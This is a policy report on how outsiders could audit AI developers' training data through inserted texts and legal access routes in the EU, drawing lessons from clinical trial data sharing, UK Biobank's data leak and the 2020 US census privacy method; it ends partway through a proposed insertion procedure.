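By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for social media data, and some concerned AI features. A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026).

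One group may have gained vetted access since. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, September 2026) says that AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, was already using it to investigate Google. AlgorithmWatch's own article, *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, describes only the request, which the group filed in October 2025 to find out how many people still visit websites after reading Google's AI-written answers. The group had first tried to use Article 40 in February 2024, when the rules were supposed to start, but had to wait 20 months for the procedure to exist.

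The Commission enforces Article 40 against the companies, and its actions so far have concerned access to public data. It has fined X and accepted binding promises from AliExpress, an online marketplace. Neither case shows how regulators would treat a claim that internal data is a trade secret.

### Which route could carry an assignment record

ChatGPT will soon come under the same rules. The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that it counts as a very large search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The extra duties will apply by January 2027. ChatGPT's search function alone has 159.1 million users in the EU.

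It is unclear whether these duties extend to training data. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that they could, because a search engine must assess risks from its "related systems", and training data affects what ChatGPT tells people. The Irish regulator says that researchers who meet the conditions may request any type of data. But the Act never defines "data", and *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) finds that platforms read the word narrowly, as ready-made sets of anonymous statistics. OpenAI may well do the same.

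An assignment record might still be easier to request than the corpus. The Commission's examples of suitable data include the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a feature to different users. Like an assignment record, these results document an experiment the company ran. The researcher would also have to connect the request to a systemic risk. That looks feasible for a study of leaked personal data, because privacy is a fundamental right, but harder for a study of inflated test scores.

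The researcher would also need the model's token probabilities for each text. Article 40 covers only data that a company holds, so OpenAI could answer that it had never calculated these probabilities.

If a developer had inserted texts into its training data, the AI Office could request the record of them under Article 91 of the AI Act. Where the conditions for an evaluation were met, it could also have experts run a membership test under Article 92 to check whether the model was trained on those texts. These powers make the office the strongest route to an audit that a developer doesn't want. However, the public might learn little about the result, and outside researchers couldn't try better tests on the same texts.

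The public summary would reach the most people. Its template has no field for an assignment record, but developers are free to link to one, and the Commission could add a field when it next revises the template. Publishing the record would raise fewer secrecy problems than the list of websites already does.

None of these routes requires a developer to insert texts. Under the detailed rules for Article 40, a company can't be expected to hand over data that doesn't exist. The AI Office also can't obtain records of an experiment if nobody ran one.

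Article 55 of the AI Act comes closest to such a duty. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them using standard methods that reflect the state of the art. If Europe's standards bodies adopted random insertion as one of those methods, developers would have a strong reason to use it, though they could argue that memorised novels are not a risk on the scale the article covers.

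Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold for systemic risk, and they may learn this before training starts. The Commission could then ask for insertions into the training data while they are still possible, but under the present rules the developer could decline.

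## Medical data: trial reports, patient-level data and secure analysis

Outsiders have been checking companies' medical data for longer than they have been checking AI training data. A clinical trial compares a new treatment with a placebo or an existing treatment, usually by assigning patients to one or the other at random. The company that pays for the trial keeps the records, and for decades most outsiders saw only the short papers it published in journals. Outsiders can now sometimes download redacted reports, receive patient-level data (a separate record for each patient) through an intermediary, or analyse records in a secure environment without taking copies away.

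| Case | What outsiders receive | Who paid | Why the holder cooperated | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 0070 | Redacted trial reports | Drug companies prepare them and a regulator checks them | Companies need the regulator's assessment to sell a medicine | Publication mostly stopped for nearly five years |
| Medtronic and Yale | Patient-level data, at first for two chosen teams | Medtronic | Safety warnings and a US Senate inquiry | The review came 11 years after the product went on sale |
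| OpenSAFELY | Statistics computed where the records are stored | Public and charitable funders, with free help from a software company | The COVID-19 emergency | No well-known leak, but researchers can't look at odd records |
| UK Biobank | Copies of records until 2024, then access on a controlled platform | Charities, public funders and researchers' fees | It exists to supply data for research | Researchers posted records online, and other people offered some for sale |

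### Publishing trial reports after redaction

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses applications to sell medicines across the European Union. For each trial, the applicant must submit a clinical study report, which can run to thousands of pages. The agency has published these reports since October 2016 under its Policy 0070, according to EMA's *Clinical data publication*. The policy covers new medicines submitted since the start of 2015, whether or not the application succeeded.

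The published package includes the company's summaries, the study reports and three appendices: the trial's protocol (its plan), a description of the statistical methods, and a blank copy of the form doctors used to record each patient's details. Anyone can register and read the documents on screen or download them. The package doesn't include patient-level data. According to Mondaq's *EMA relaunches Policy 0070 on publication of clinical data*, the policy allows EMA to publish this data eventually, but EMA has suggested that it won't start soon.

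The company has to anonymise the reports first. If a report mentions a 91-year-old woman in Malta with a rare blood disease, the company could black out her age and country, or replace them with "over 80" and "southern Europe", which leaves researchers more to use. It must also publish an explanation of how it anonymised the reports and how much useful information this removed.

EMA recommends that the risk of identifying a patient be no higher than 0.09, according to Parexel, a company that runs trials for drug makers. A patient who shares the same visible details with at least ten other people roughly meets this limit, because a guess among 11 people has a one in 11 chance of being right. Parexel found that only one of the 11 sets of reports published in 2021 used a quantitative method to assess the risk.

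A company can also ask to black out commercially confidential information, but it must justify each redaction. EMA reviews the proposal, and the company then revises the documents as the agency recommends. The agency generally considers clinical data not to be confidential. EMA (2023) reports that, for its COVID-19 publications, companies proposed confidential redactions in seven of 46 procedures, and the agency accepted some in three. The accepted redactions affected 21 pages, or about 0.01% of the total, which implies that EMA published roughly 200,000 pages. These figures suggest that study reports contain few passages that a company can justify redacting as commercially confidential, although makers of COVID-19 vaccines and treatments may have been unusually willing to disclose because they needed the public's trust.

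Drug companies fought EMA in court over a related practice, the release of reports to people who request them under the EU's freedom-of-information rules. AbbVie sued in 2013 to protect its reports on the arthritis drug Humira, and dropped the case the following year after agreeing on redactions. PTC Therapeutics, which makes a drug for muscular dystrophy, and Merck's animal-health business also sued. The EU's General Court ruled against both in 2018, and the Court of Justice dismissed their appeals in January 2020. The judges refused to presume that a whole report was confidential. A company had to identify particular passages and explain how disclosing them would harm it. A judge in California similarly found xAI's trade-secret claim too general.

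EMA eventually suspended publication, except for COVID-19 products, because it had to move from London to Amsterdam after Brexit and then the pandemic began. *EMA Looks For Efficiencies For Companies* (Citeline) dates the suspension to 2018, and *Clinical Trial Data Sharing Under EMA Policy 0070* (Slipka, 2024) puts the gap at nearly five years. The agency's website had published 54 sets of documents covering 50 medicines in its first year, so the suspension probably kept many reports from the public.

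EMA resumed publication in September 2023, starting with medicines that contain new active substances, and planned to expand it from April 2025. It has also had to work out what to do about the reports it didn't publish during the suspension. It now shares some of the work with Canada's health regulator, which has a similar policy. Drug companies pay to prepare the documents, but the suspension shows that a publication rule also depends on the regulator having enough staff to check them.

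### What readers found in the Tamiflu reports

A dispute over the flu drug Tamiflu shows what outsiders can learn from full study reports. In 2009, during the swine flu pandemic, the Japanese paediatrician Keiji Hayashi questioned a review by Cochrane, a network of researchers that assesses medical evidence. The review had concluded that Tamiflu reduced complications such as pneumonia, relying on a paper that pooled ten trials by the manufacturer, Roche. Only two of those trials had appeared in full in journals.

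The Cochrane reviewers asked Roche for the study reports. Roche promised in December 2009 to provide them but supplied only parts at first. The reviewers didn't have the complete set until 2013, after a long joint campaign with the medical journal *BMJ*. EMA had meanwhile released some of the reports it held.

The reviewers published their results in April 2014. Across 20 trials, Tamiflu shortened symptoms in adults by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It didn't clearly reduce hospital admissions, and it made nausea and vomiting more common. By then the British government had spent £424 million stockpiling Tamiflu.

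The blank forms mattered because they showed how the trials had recorded pneumonia. Tamiflu appeared to reduce pneumonia, but patients had reported many of the cases themselves and nobody had confirmed them. In the five trials that used a more detailed form for recording pneumonia, the effect was not statistically significant. Someone reading only the journal papers would have had little chance of noticing this.

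In 2015, Joanna Dobson and colleagues, funded by Roche, analysed patient-level data from nine trials and reached a more favourable conclusion. Among patients with confirmed flu, Tamiflu cut the share with chest complications that needed antibiotics from 8.7% to 4.9%, and the share admitted to hospital from 1.7% to 0.6%. Cochrane's main results covered everyone in the trials, including people who turned out not to have flu. Doctors who prescribe Tamiflu often don't know whether the patient has flu, so either approach is defensible. The reports didn't settle whether governments should stockpile the drug, but the two sides could now argue about the same trials.

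### Medtronic's trials and two independent teams

Readers of study reports still depend on the company's own analysis. Researchers need patient-level data to redo that analysis. Medtronic, a US maker of medical devices, gave such data to Yale University in 2011.

The product was rhBMP-2, a protein that makes bone grow. Surgeons use it to join bones in the spine instead of grafting bone from the patient's hip. It went on sale in the United States in 2002 under the name Infuse. *A Narrative Review on Recombinant Human Bone Morphogenetic Protein 2* describes how pressure on Medtronic grew. In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration warned of life-threatening complications when surgeons used the product in the neck, a use it hadn't approved. In 2011, Carragee and colleagues put the complication rate in spinal surgery at 20% to 70%. Medtronic-sponsored papers covering 780 patients had reported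 no harm from the product. That June, US Senate staff opened an inquiry, which found that the company had been heavily involved in drafting and editing papers by its paid consultants.

In August 2011, Medtronic agreed to release its data through the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project. It paid Yale about $2.5 million for an independent review. Low, Ross and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials*, describe how the review worked:

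1. YODA invited outside researchers to apply and chose two teams with experience of such reviews, from the University of York in England and Oregon Health & Science University.
2. It combined the teams' suggestions into a common list of research questions.
3. In December 2011, it gave both teams the records of 2,091 patients from 17 trials, along with the protocols, internal reports and 1,229 reports of adverse events. The records didn't include names.
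4. The teams worked separately. They sent any questions to a coordinator at YODA and had no direct contact with Medtronic.
5. Separate groups of reviewers commented on each team's draft. A Medtronic representative could comment too.
6. The teams published their results on the same day in June 2013.

The work took 22 months from the agreement to publication. The table shows the main results as relative risks, so 2 means that an outcome was twice as common with the protein. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and chance could easily explain a result whose range includes 1.

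| Outcome | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Bones joined at 24 months | 1.14 (1.03 to 1.25) | 1.05 (0.88 to 1.24) for surgery from the front; 1.16 (0.96 to 1.41) from the back |
| Cancer by 24 months | Not reported | 3.45 (1.98 to 6.00) |
| Cancer by 48 months | 1.98 (0.86 to 4.54) | 1.82 (0.84 to 3.95) |

The York team combined all types of surgery and found that the protein helped bones to join. The Oregon team analysed each type separately, which left fewer patients in each group, and found no clear benefit, although the two teams' estimates were close. On cancer, the teams nearly agreed about the risk by 48 months, but only the Oregon team reported the result at 24 months, which looked much more alarming. It advised caution because the cancers were of different kinds.

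The two teams' practical conclusions differed less than their statistical results. York found that the protein reduced pain too little to matter to patients, while Oregon found it hard to identify any clear reason to use the product. Even so, an analysis by only one team would have given the public a misleading sense of certainty. *A Narrative Review* reports that neither analysis found a significant difference in how often bones joined, but York's did find one.

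Both teams also found serious gaps in the published papers. Oregon concluded that early articles had misrepresented the product's benefits and harms by reporting results selectively, publishing some more than once and leaving out adverse events. York found that the papers contained only part of the safety data Medtronic had collected. These findings may be the best argument for giving outsiders the underlying records, because nobody could have established them from the papers alone.

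The teams registered short versions of their plans in February 2012, more than two months after receiving the data, and left out the detailed methods. A critic could therefore suspect that the results influenced their choice of methods, although both teams had also given YODA full plans. The comparison by Low and colleagues isn't fully independent, since its authors include people from YODA and both teams.

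YODA later made the Medtronic data available to other researchers on request. Janssen, the drug business of Johnson & Johnson, adopted YODA's system without a scandal like Medtronic's. It uses YODA as an independent panel to judge requests for its trial data, according to Tapia-Calle, Aguilar and colleagues in *Safety, reactogenicity, and immunogenicity of Ad26.COV2.S*. Researchers must submit a defined analysis plan. Vivli, a nonprofit that began operating in 2018, offers a similar service for trials from many companies and universities, and can let researchers work on the data in a secure environment.

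With an independent panel, a company can't simply turn down requests from its critics, but it still decides whether to join and which trials to offer.

### OpenSAFELY: running code without seeing the records

Patient-level data is harder to control once copies have left the holder. OpenSAFELY, which researchers in Oxford and London set up in 2020 for NHS England, lets researchers analyse the records of family doctors' patients without copying or reading them. Remote analysis lets an auditor query a company's data in a similar way.

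Two software companies, TPP and EMIS, store the records of nearly all general practices in England. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people with asthma were more likely to die of COVID-19. She writes a program to compare adults who have asthma with those who don't, then tests it on invented records. OpenSAFELY runs the program inside the software company's data centre. The output is a table of totals or statistics, which trained staff check before release to make sure it doesn't reveal anything about an individual. For example, if only two people in a group had died, they would remove that number.

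A public log shows each project and when its code ran, and the code also becomes public. A researcher who tried to look up a politician's diagnosis would leave evidence that anyone could find. UK Biobank also keeps logs on its platform, but normally only its staff and contractors can read them.

The first results appeared in May 2020, weeks after the work began. In the full study, Elizabeth Williamson and colleagues analysed the records of 17 million adults, of whom nearly 11,000 had died of COVID-19. Black and South Asian people had died at almost one and a half times the rate of white people, even after the researchers allowed for age, other illnesses and poverty. A study of that size would normally have required somebody to collect a copy of much of the country's medical records.

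The pandemic explains much of the cooperation. The government had issued emergency notices that allowed health organisations to use patient data to respond to COVID-19, and TPP provided its data centre and expertise for free. Public and charitable funders paid for most of the rest. In 2025, the government approved a pilot that extended the system to research on other conditions, so the system no longer depends entirely on the emergency.

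Secure analysis is somewhat less convenient for researchers, because they can't scroll through the records to find out why a result looks strange and have to write another program instead. Writing that program is easier for medical records than it would be for a training corpus, because doctors record most diagnoses with standard codes.

### UK Biobank's downloads

UK Biobank is a charity that recruited 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010. It holds their genetic data, body scans, medical histories and questionnaire answers. More than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used the data, and over 18,000 papers have come from it, according to Rocher and Morley in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*.

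When UK Biobank opened access in 2012, approved researchers downloaded the records they needed, without names, addresses or exact dates of birth. Their institutions signed a contract promising to keep the data secure and delete it at the end of the project. A review by a committee of board members and outside experts (UK Biobank, 2026) shows how hard this promise was to enforce. Researchers on more than 4,000 projects had received copies by mid-2024. About 700 institutions had failed to confirm that they had deleted theirs.

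UK Biobank began building a controlled platform in 2020, with £20 million from Wellcome, a medical research foundation. It did so mainly because the volunteers' full genomes were too large for researchers to download, rather than to protect privacy. The platform opened to all approved researchers in 2021, but they could still download most kinds of data other than full genomes. In 2024, UK Biobank began requiring nearly everyone to use the platform, though projects that already had copies of the data could keep them until their contracts ended.

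Some of the downloaded data had already appeared on the public internet. Journals often ask researchers to publish their code, and some researchers uploaded patient records along with it. In March 2026, after The Guardian had investigated, UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, wrote to the volunteers that the charity had first found such a case in 2022 and had since introduced compulsory training and daily searches. Rocher and Morley report that the charity had sent at least 80 legal notices asking for data to be taken down. One exposed file listed hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people.

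The Guardian also identified one volunteer's record from two facts about her. Collins replied that the method hadn't failed, because the volunteer had given the newspaper the information herself. This is a weak defence, since a relative or colleague might well know the same facts. Rocher and Morley argue that even incomplete medical records are often unique, so removing names isn't enough. UK Biobank maintains that it knows of no volunteer whom an outsider has identified without the volunteer's help.

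### Records for sale

Collins told UK Biobank's volunteers in March that he saw no cause for concern. On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher warned the charity that somebody was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found three listings that appeared to offer patient-level data, including one that advertised records for all 500,000 volunteers.

In two of the three cases, the hospital reported that someone not registered on the project had used a colleague's account. The platform blocked downloads of the original files but let users export their results, and nobody checked what the results files contained. According to the committee, the sellers probably altered the records and exported them as though they were results.

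The campaign group medConfidential had already noticed this weakness in March, remarking in its *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that the platform seemed to have no output checking. UK Biobank also knew about the gap, and in February had started looking for a company to build an automatic checker.

Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. But the committee acknowledges that it relied heavily on what the hospitals told it and could verify little. Coded participant numbers in the sellers' screenshots helped staff trace the data to particular projects. In one case, though, the screenshot pointed to a hospital in Beijing and the dataset to one in Shanghai, and nobody has explained why.

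On 23 April, UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone, including thousands of researchers who had done nothing wrong, and stopped analyses that were still running. Researchers complained of missed or threatened thesis deadlines and of losing time they had paid for. UK Biobank covered the cost of storing their data during the closure and later extended every project by six months.

UK Biobank wrote to about 425,000 of its volunteers, and by 22 May only 276 had asked to withdraw. The committee found that people were angriest about hearing the news from the media first.

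The next safeguard, checking every results file, would take more than 80 full-time staff if done by hand, so UK Biobank plans to automate most of the work in 2027. The charity announced in *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026) that the platform would reopen in stages from September, at first without downloads. The reopening was delayed. An outside security company approved the platform in October, but in mid-November UK Biobank was still waiting for permission from the government and the bodies that supply its health data, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* invites researchers to discuss the "staged reopening" on 16 December.

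The committee seems too confident in expecting output checks to make a repeat impossible, because anyone who can view a record can also photograph the screen. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that the holder must keep watching how researchers use the data, because approving them beforehand isn't enough. UK Biobank's suppliers had reached a similar view by 2025, when NHS England and the government agreed with the charity that it wouldn't put new records from family doctors on the platform until output checks were in place. Organisations can impose such conditions when they control data that somebody else wants, but individual volunteers can't.

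The committee also warns that if researchers train an AI model on the volunteers' records and take the model away, someone might be able to prompt it to reproduce those records, as can happen with language models. A checker that looks for tables of patients wouldn't catch this. UK Biobank would need to test each model for memorisation before releasing it, perhaps by inserting invented patient records into the training data.

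### Where the comparison with training data fails

Safeguards on medical data exist mainly to protect patients. A company running a trial knows who they are and has asked for their consent, and it can anonymise a table by replacing exact ages with age ranges. An AI developer can't ask permission from everyone mentioned on billions of web pages. It also can't disguise a novel much without making the text useless to an author searching for her own sentences.

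Inserted texts avoid this problem if the developer invents them or takes them from old books. The developer could let anyone download these texts, as EMA does with study reports, and would not need a locked platform or a team of 80 people to check results.

Regulators also have more power over medicines than over language models. EMA already has a drug company's study reports, because the company had to submit them to sell the drug. Developers can release a language model in Europe without first sending anyone the training corpus, so the AI Office has to know what to ask for. Medtronic in 2011 looks more like an AI company facing lawsuits and political pressure. It paid for an independent review when doubts about its published results had become a serious problem. A developer whose customers aren't asking about memorisation has less reason to do the same.

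A trial also produces a fixed set of records, because it enrols a known number of patients and the company closes the database at the end. Both of YODA's teams could therefore be sure that they were analysing the same 2,091 people. A training corpus changes as the developer filters it, removes duplicates and decides how often to repeat each source, and different models may use different versions. OpenAI had already deleted two datasets of pirated books by the time authors sued it. An inspector may have to establish which data a model was trained on before she can analyse it.

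The assignment record resembles trial data much more than the corpus does. Like a trial's list of who received the drug or the placebo, it lets outsiders redo the comparison with methods the company didn't choose. But Medtronic had 17 trials to share, while most developers would have only one training run for each large model. Two teams could check each other's analysis of that run, but not whether a second run would give the same result.

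## The 2020 United States census: letting outsiders test a privacy method

Two releases in 2006 showed that removing names doesn't always protect people. AOL, an internet company, published about 20 million web searches by about 650,000 people, with each name replaced by a number. One person had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and for people surnamed Arnold, which helped New York Times reporters identify her as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow who lived there. Netflix published about 100 million film ratings for a contest to improve its recommendations. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a few ratings with rough dates were usually enough to single out one subscriber. They also apparently matched two subscribers to reviewers on a public film site.

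Both companies had published separate records for each person. The US Census Bureau mostly publishes totals, but its own staff found that they could reconstruct individual records from the 2010 census totals. The Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census, but first let outsiders try the method on 2010 data.

### Rebuilding records from published tables

The Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them for single census blocks, the smallest areas it uses. Some blocks have only one resident. To protect privacy, the Bureau had swapped the records of some households between areas before it made the tables.

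Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, describe how the attack works. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table shows that this person was white, another that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he wasn't Hispanic. Combining the tables gives his record. For a larger block, software searches for a list of people that agrees with every table. One block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, has only one such list.

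The researchers did this for the whole country with 34 sets of tables. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one list was possible when most adult ages were grouped into ranges such as 30 to 34. An outsider can establish this without seeing any confidential data. The lists reproduce the Bureau's file after the swapping, so some records describe a household from elsewhere.

The rebuilt records have no names, so an attacker would search a commercial database for someone of the same sex and age on the same block, then add the race and ethnicity from the rebuilt record to that person's entry.

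### Matches that could occur by chance

The Bureau first reported that 46.48% of the rebuilt records matched somebody on the block by exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) objected that the Bureau had never compared this figure with the match rate from guessing. They simulated blocks of realistic sizes, drew ages and sexes at random, and found a resident of the same age and sex 52.6% of the time. Giving everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity would be right in 77.8% of cases. Combining the two guesses would therefore match about 40.9% of records on all four characteristics.

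That baseline is probably too high. If a block has one woman aged 40 and the guesser draws three such women, the simulation counts three matches, while the Bureau's method lets each resident match only once. But the Bureau's own later figures support the objection. The table gives the percentage of inferences about race and ethnicity that were correct when the attacker used commercial data from around 2010.

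| Basis for the inference | Everyone | People who stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Records rebuilt from the 2010 tables | 41.2 | 95.4 |
| The block's most common answer | 45.9 | 3.3 |
| A random guess in proportion to the block's answers | 39.9 | 20.9 |

For the whole population, guessing that people resemble their neighbours works better than the attack. (All three figures are low partly because the commercial data often had people at the wrong address.) Abowd and colleagues argue that such guesses aren't leaks. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents are white, so anyone can guess a resident's race whether or not she answered the census.

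The last column covers people whose answers differ from the most common one on their block, who are the only resident there of their sex and age group, and who live where only one list is possible. It is limited to those whom the commercial data placed on the right block. Guessing mostly fails for them, but the attack is nearly always right because their own answers are in the tables. The whole group contains 3.4 million people, and the paper's abstract counts all of them as exposed in this way. However, even with the best possible outside data, the attack produced an inference for about 2.4 million of them and was right about 2.3 million.

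Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, raised a different objection, that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables. Abowd and colleagues responded by calculating that any two of these reconstructions must be identical in 70% of blocks and can differ in at most about 20% of records nationwide.

There is therefore strong evidence that the 2010 tables leaked some people's answers, but much less evidence that this harmed anyone. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, finds no documented case of an outsider revealing an identified person's answers from the decennial census. Ruggles and Van Riper doubt that anyone would go to the trouble to learn facts that are often available elsewhere. The Bureau's researchers reply that further tables could expose more sensitive facts, such as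 a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or more tenants than a lease allows.

### Trying the new method on 2010 data

The 2020 method adds random noise to nearly every count, then adjusts the results so that none is negative or fractional and all of them add up. State populations stay exact. A higher value of the privacy parameter ε means less noise and weaker protection.

To show users how this would affect their work, the Bureau ran the 2010 answers through the new software and published the results. A county planner could compare each figure with the one published after the 2010 census. According to the Census Bureau (2021), the first release came in October 2019, and others followed in May, September and November 2020 and April 2021. IPUMS NHGIS, a data project at the University of Minnesota, where Ruggles and Van Riper work, put the old and new figures into the same files. Its page on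 *differentially private 2010 census data* says the team was worried about the method, so some of the Bureau's critics were helping others test it.

The published 2010 figures used in the comparison already contained errors from swapping, so some of the differences that users found came from errors in the old figures. The Bureau kept the details of the swapping secret.

The data alarmed demographers. Alexis Santos-Lozada and colleagues reported in 2020 that the method changed the counts of minorities in small and rural areas enough to distort death rates. In 2021, Christopher Kenny and colleagues simulated electoral districts and found that the method undercounted precincts with a mix of races or party supporters. They warned that the errors could lead to violations of the rule that districts must have equal populations. Abowd and colleagues, however, cite two studies that found the data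 accurate enough for redistricting. One of these concluded that the method was about as useful as swapping and better at protecting people's privacy.

The Bureau changed the method between releases. It began to process the tables in several passes, so that later, more detailed figures had to agree with totals fixed in earlier passes, as it explained in *Release of "2010 Demonstration Metrics 2"* (2020). It also changed the type of noise and published more measures of error. After discussions with redistricting users and the Justice Department, it set a target of keeping the largest demographic group's share of an area's population within five percentage points of the published 2010 share at least 95% of the time.

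Most of the later improvement in accuracy came from raising ε. The table combines figures from that notice, the Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) and its *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics*.

| Version | ε for people | ε for housing |
|---|---|---|
| First release, October 2019 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
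| April 2021, earlier setting | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| April 2021, proposed setting | 10.3 | 1.9 |
| Final setting, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 |

The final total of 19.61 is so high that the formal guarantee means little by itself, since adding or removing one record could change the probability of a published result by a factor of about 330 million. The Bureau's repeat of its own attack gives a better reason for confidence. Abowd and colleagues processed the 2010 answers with the final settings for the fuller demographic tables and tried to rebuild the records. For the people who stand out, the share of correct inferences fell from 95% to 22%, about the same as proportional guessing, though a more sophisticated attack might do better. Swapping half of all households still left the share at 76%.

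Alabama sued to stop the new method and later dropped the case. States drew their districts with the 2020 data.

### The fight over the noisy measurement files

Researchers found the random noise easier to accept than the adjustments that followed it. Suppose a hamlet has one resident, and the software adds or subtracts three with equal probability. The noisy count is either 4 or −2, which average to the true count of 1. If the adjustment then changes −2 to 0, the average rises to 2. Because the state total is fixed, the extra people must be subtracted from the count somewhere else, probably in a larger place.

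The noisy measurement files hold the counts after the first stage. Researchers know the distribution of the noise, so they can work out margins of error from these files, much as a pollster can from the size of a sample. They can also see what the adjustments did by comparing the files with the published tables. McCartan, Simko and Imai (2023), in *Making Differential Privacy Work for Census Data Users*, call the files critical for valid statistical inference.

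In August 2021, 62 researchers asked the Bureau to release them. In July 2022, Justin Phillips, a political scientist at Columbia University, requested the 2020 file and the one behind the last 2010 test data under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many federal records. He sued after nearly four months passed without a decision. In its *Complaint* (2022), the Election Law Clinic at Harvard Law School argued that the adjustments might have inflated the populations of sparse, homogeneous areas and reduced those of dense, diverse ones, which would deprive minorities of political power and public money.

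The Census Bureau (2022) refused on 1 December. It had deleted the 2010 file in March, seven months after the researchers' letter, along with other test files. It had made about 700 such files, each about 950 gigabytes, and considered keeping them wasteful. It withheld the 2020 file under the law that protects census answers, citing a recent ruling that the law covers information that could make people's answers easier to reconstruct. Phillips could instead apply to use the 2020 file in a secure research centre.

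The second reason is hard to reconcile with the Bureau's method. The privacy guarantee, measured by ε, already applies to the noisy counts and doesn't depend on later adjustments. If the Bureau considered an ε of 19.61 safe for the published tables, it had no formal reason to treat the noisy counts differently. It may have had a practical reason, since the noisy files contain more detail than the tables and such a high ε allows substantial leaks.

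Seven weeks later, the Bureau changed its mind. The *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2023) attributes this to public demand. In January 2023, the committee that approves census releases agreed to create new 2010 files, which came out on 3 April. In March, it agreed to release the 2020 files. Phillips dropped his suit in return for a promise that he would have the 2020 redistricting file by 23 August. The notes that accompany the public version are dated 15 June, 22 months after states received the data for drawing their districts.

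Many researchers still couldn't use the files. McCartan and colleagues had to convert the first release into a workable format, and they published advice on how to package the next one. *Incompatibilities Between Current Practices in Statistical Data Analysis and Differential Privacy* (2023) observes that most analysts lack the training or computing power to make the corrections. John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, argues that the dispute should not be about the files. In *Noisy Measurements Are Important* (2023), he proposes redesigning the published tables so that the Bureau can take fewer measurements and skip the adjustments.

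In 2024, Kenny, McCartan and others used the files for an evaluation that outsiders could not have done from the published tables alone. Their results were more favorable to the Bureau than the complaint had been. They found that the noisy counts were too erratic to use directly, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people, but that the adjustments greatly reduced the noise. The final figures were about as accurate as those produced by swapping, though errors could still be large in places with few people.

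### The ban on noise

Under current policy, the Bureau will not use the method in the next census. On 4 June 2026, the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, banned noise in all new statistical products. The department says noise had undermined confidence in its statistics. Its *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) tells the Bureau to publish less detailed figures instead and to withhold figures only as a last resort. The ban also covers swapping, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). Abowd told NPR that the 2030 redistricting data would lose so much detail that most mapmakers would probably find it unusable, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

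The order took effect immediately and without public comment, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026). Years of public testing had improved the 2020 method but hadn't won it lasting political support. Openness may have made the method an easier target, because users could measure the errors it caused but had never been able to measure the errors caused by swapping. The Bureau plans to publish test data for a replacement in mid-2027.

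### How the census files compare with an assignment record

The demonstration data and the noisy files let outsiders check a method without seeing the confidential answers, much as an assignment record would. Census users had to compare this material with published figures that contained hidden errors from swapping, whereas held-out texts would give an auditor a cleaner comparison.

The Bureau had a harder confidentiality problem than a developer would. The law required it to protect everyone's answers, and its test files came from real answers, so each release carried some risk to real people. A developer can avoid that risk by choosing which texts to insert. But the Bureau had no competitors, so it could publish its software's settings and errors without helping a rival, and its users were asking for that information because they depended on the figures.

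The Bureau could also repeat the experiment cheaply. It processed the 2010 data hundreds of times and changed the method before using it on the 2020 answers. A developer usually trains its largest model only once, so an audit's findings can improve only the next model.

Phillips could sue because the Bureau is a federal agency. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to private companies, so a researcher couldn't bring a similar case if OpenAI or Google turned them down.

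## What a release by a commercial developer would require

No law in California or the EU requires a developer to insert texts into its training data, so a release would depend on a company agreeing to one before it trains the model. Suppose a developer plans to train a closed model, which customers can use but not download, on 15 trillion tokens. It agrees with an outside evaluation institute to insert several thousand texts and to publish the assignment record when the model goes on sale.

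### From choosing the texts to handing over the record

The institute and the developer's data team start by choosing 6,000 texts averaging 200 tokens each, split equally among new exam questions, passages from little-known old books and invented emails. The developer's lawyers check that the company may publish all of them. Engineers then search the corpus for existing copies, because a passage that already appears on 40 web pages can't serve as a held-out text. They also group near-identical questions so that they can add each group to the corpus or hold it out as a whole.

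Next, the institute randomly assigns each text a number of copies. Within each kind of text, equal numbers get 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 copies, as in Hubble. That makes 341,000 copies, or about 68 million tokens. A developer that made the draw alone could try thousands of assignments and keep one that gave the most copies to texts that are hard to memorise. The institute should therefore make the draw, or both sides could base it on a lottery result announced after they have fixed the list of texts.

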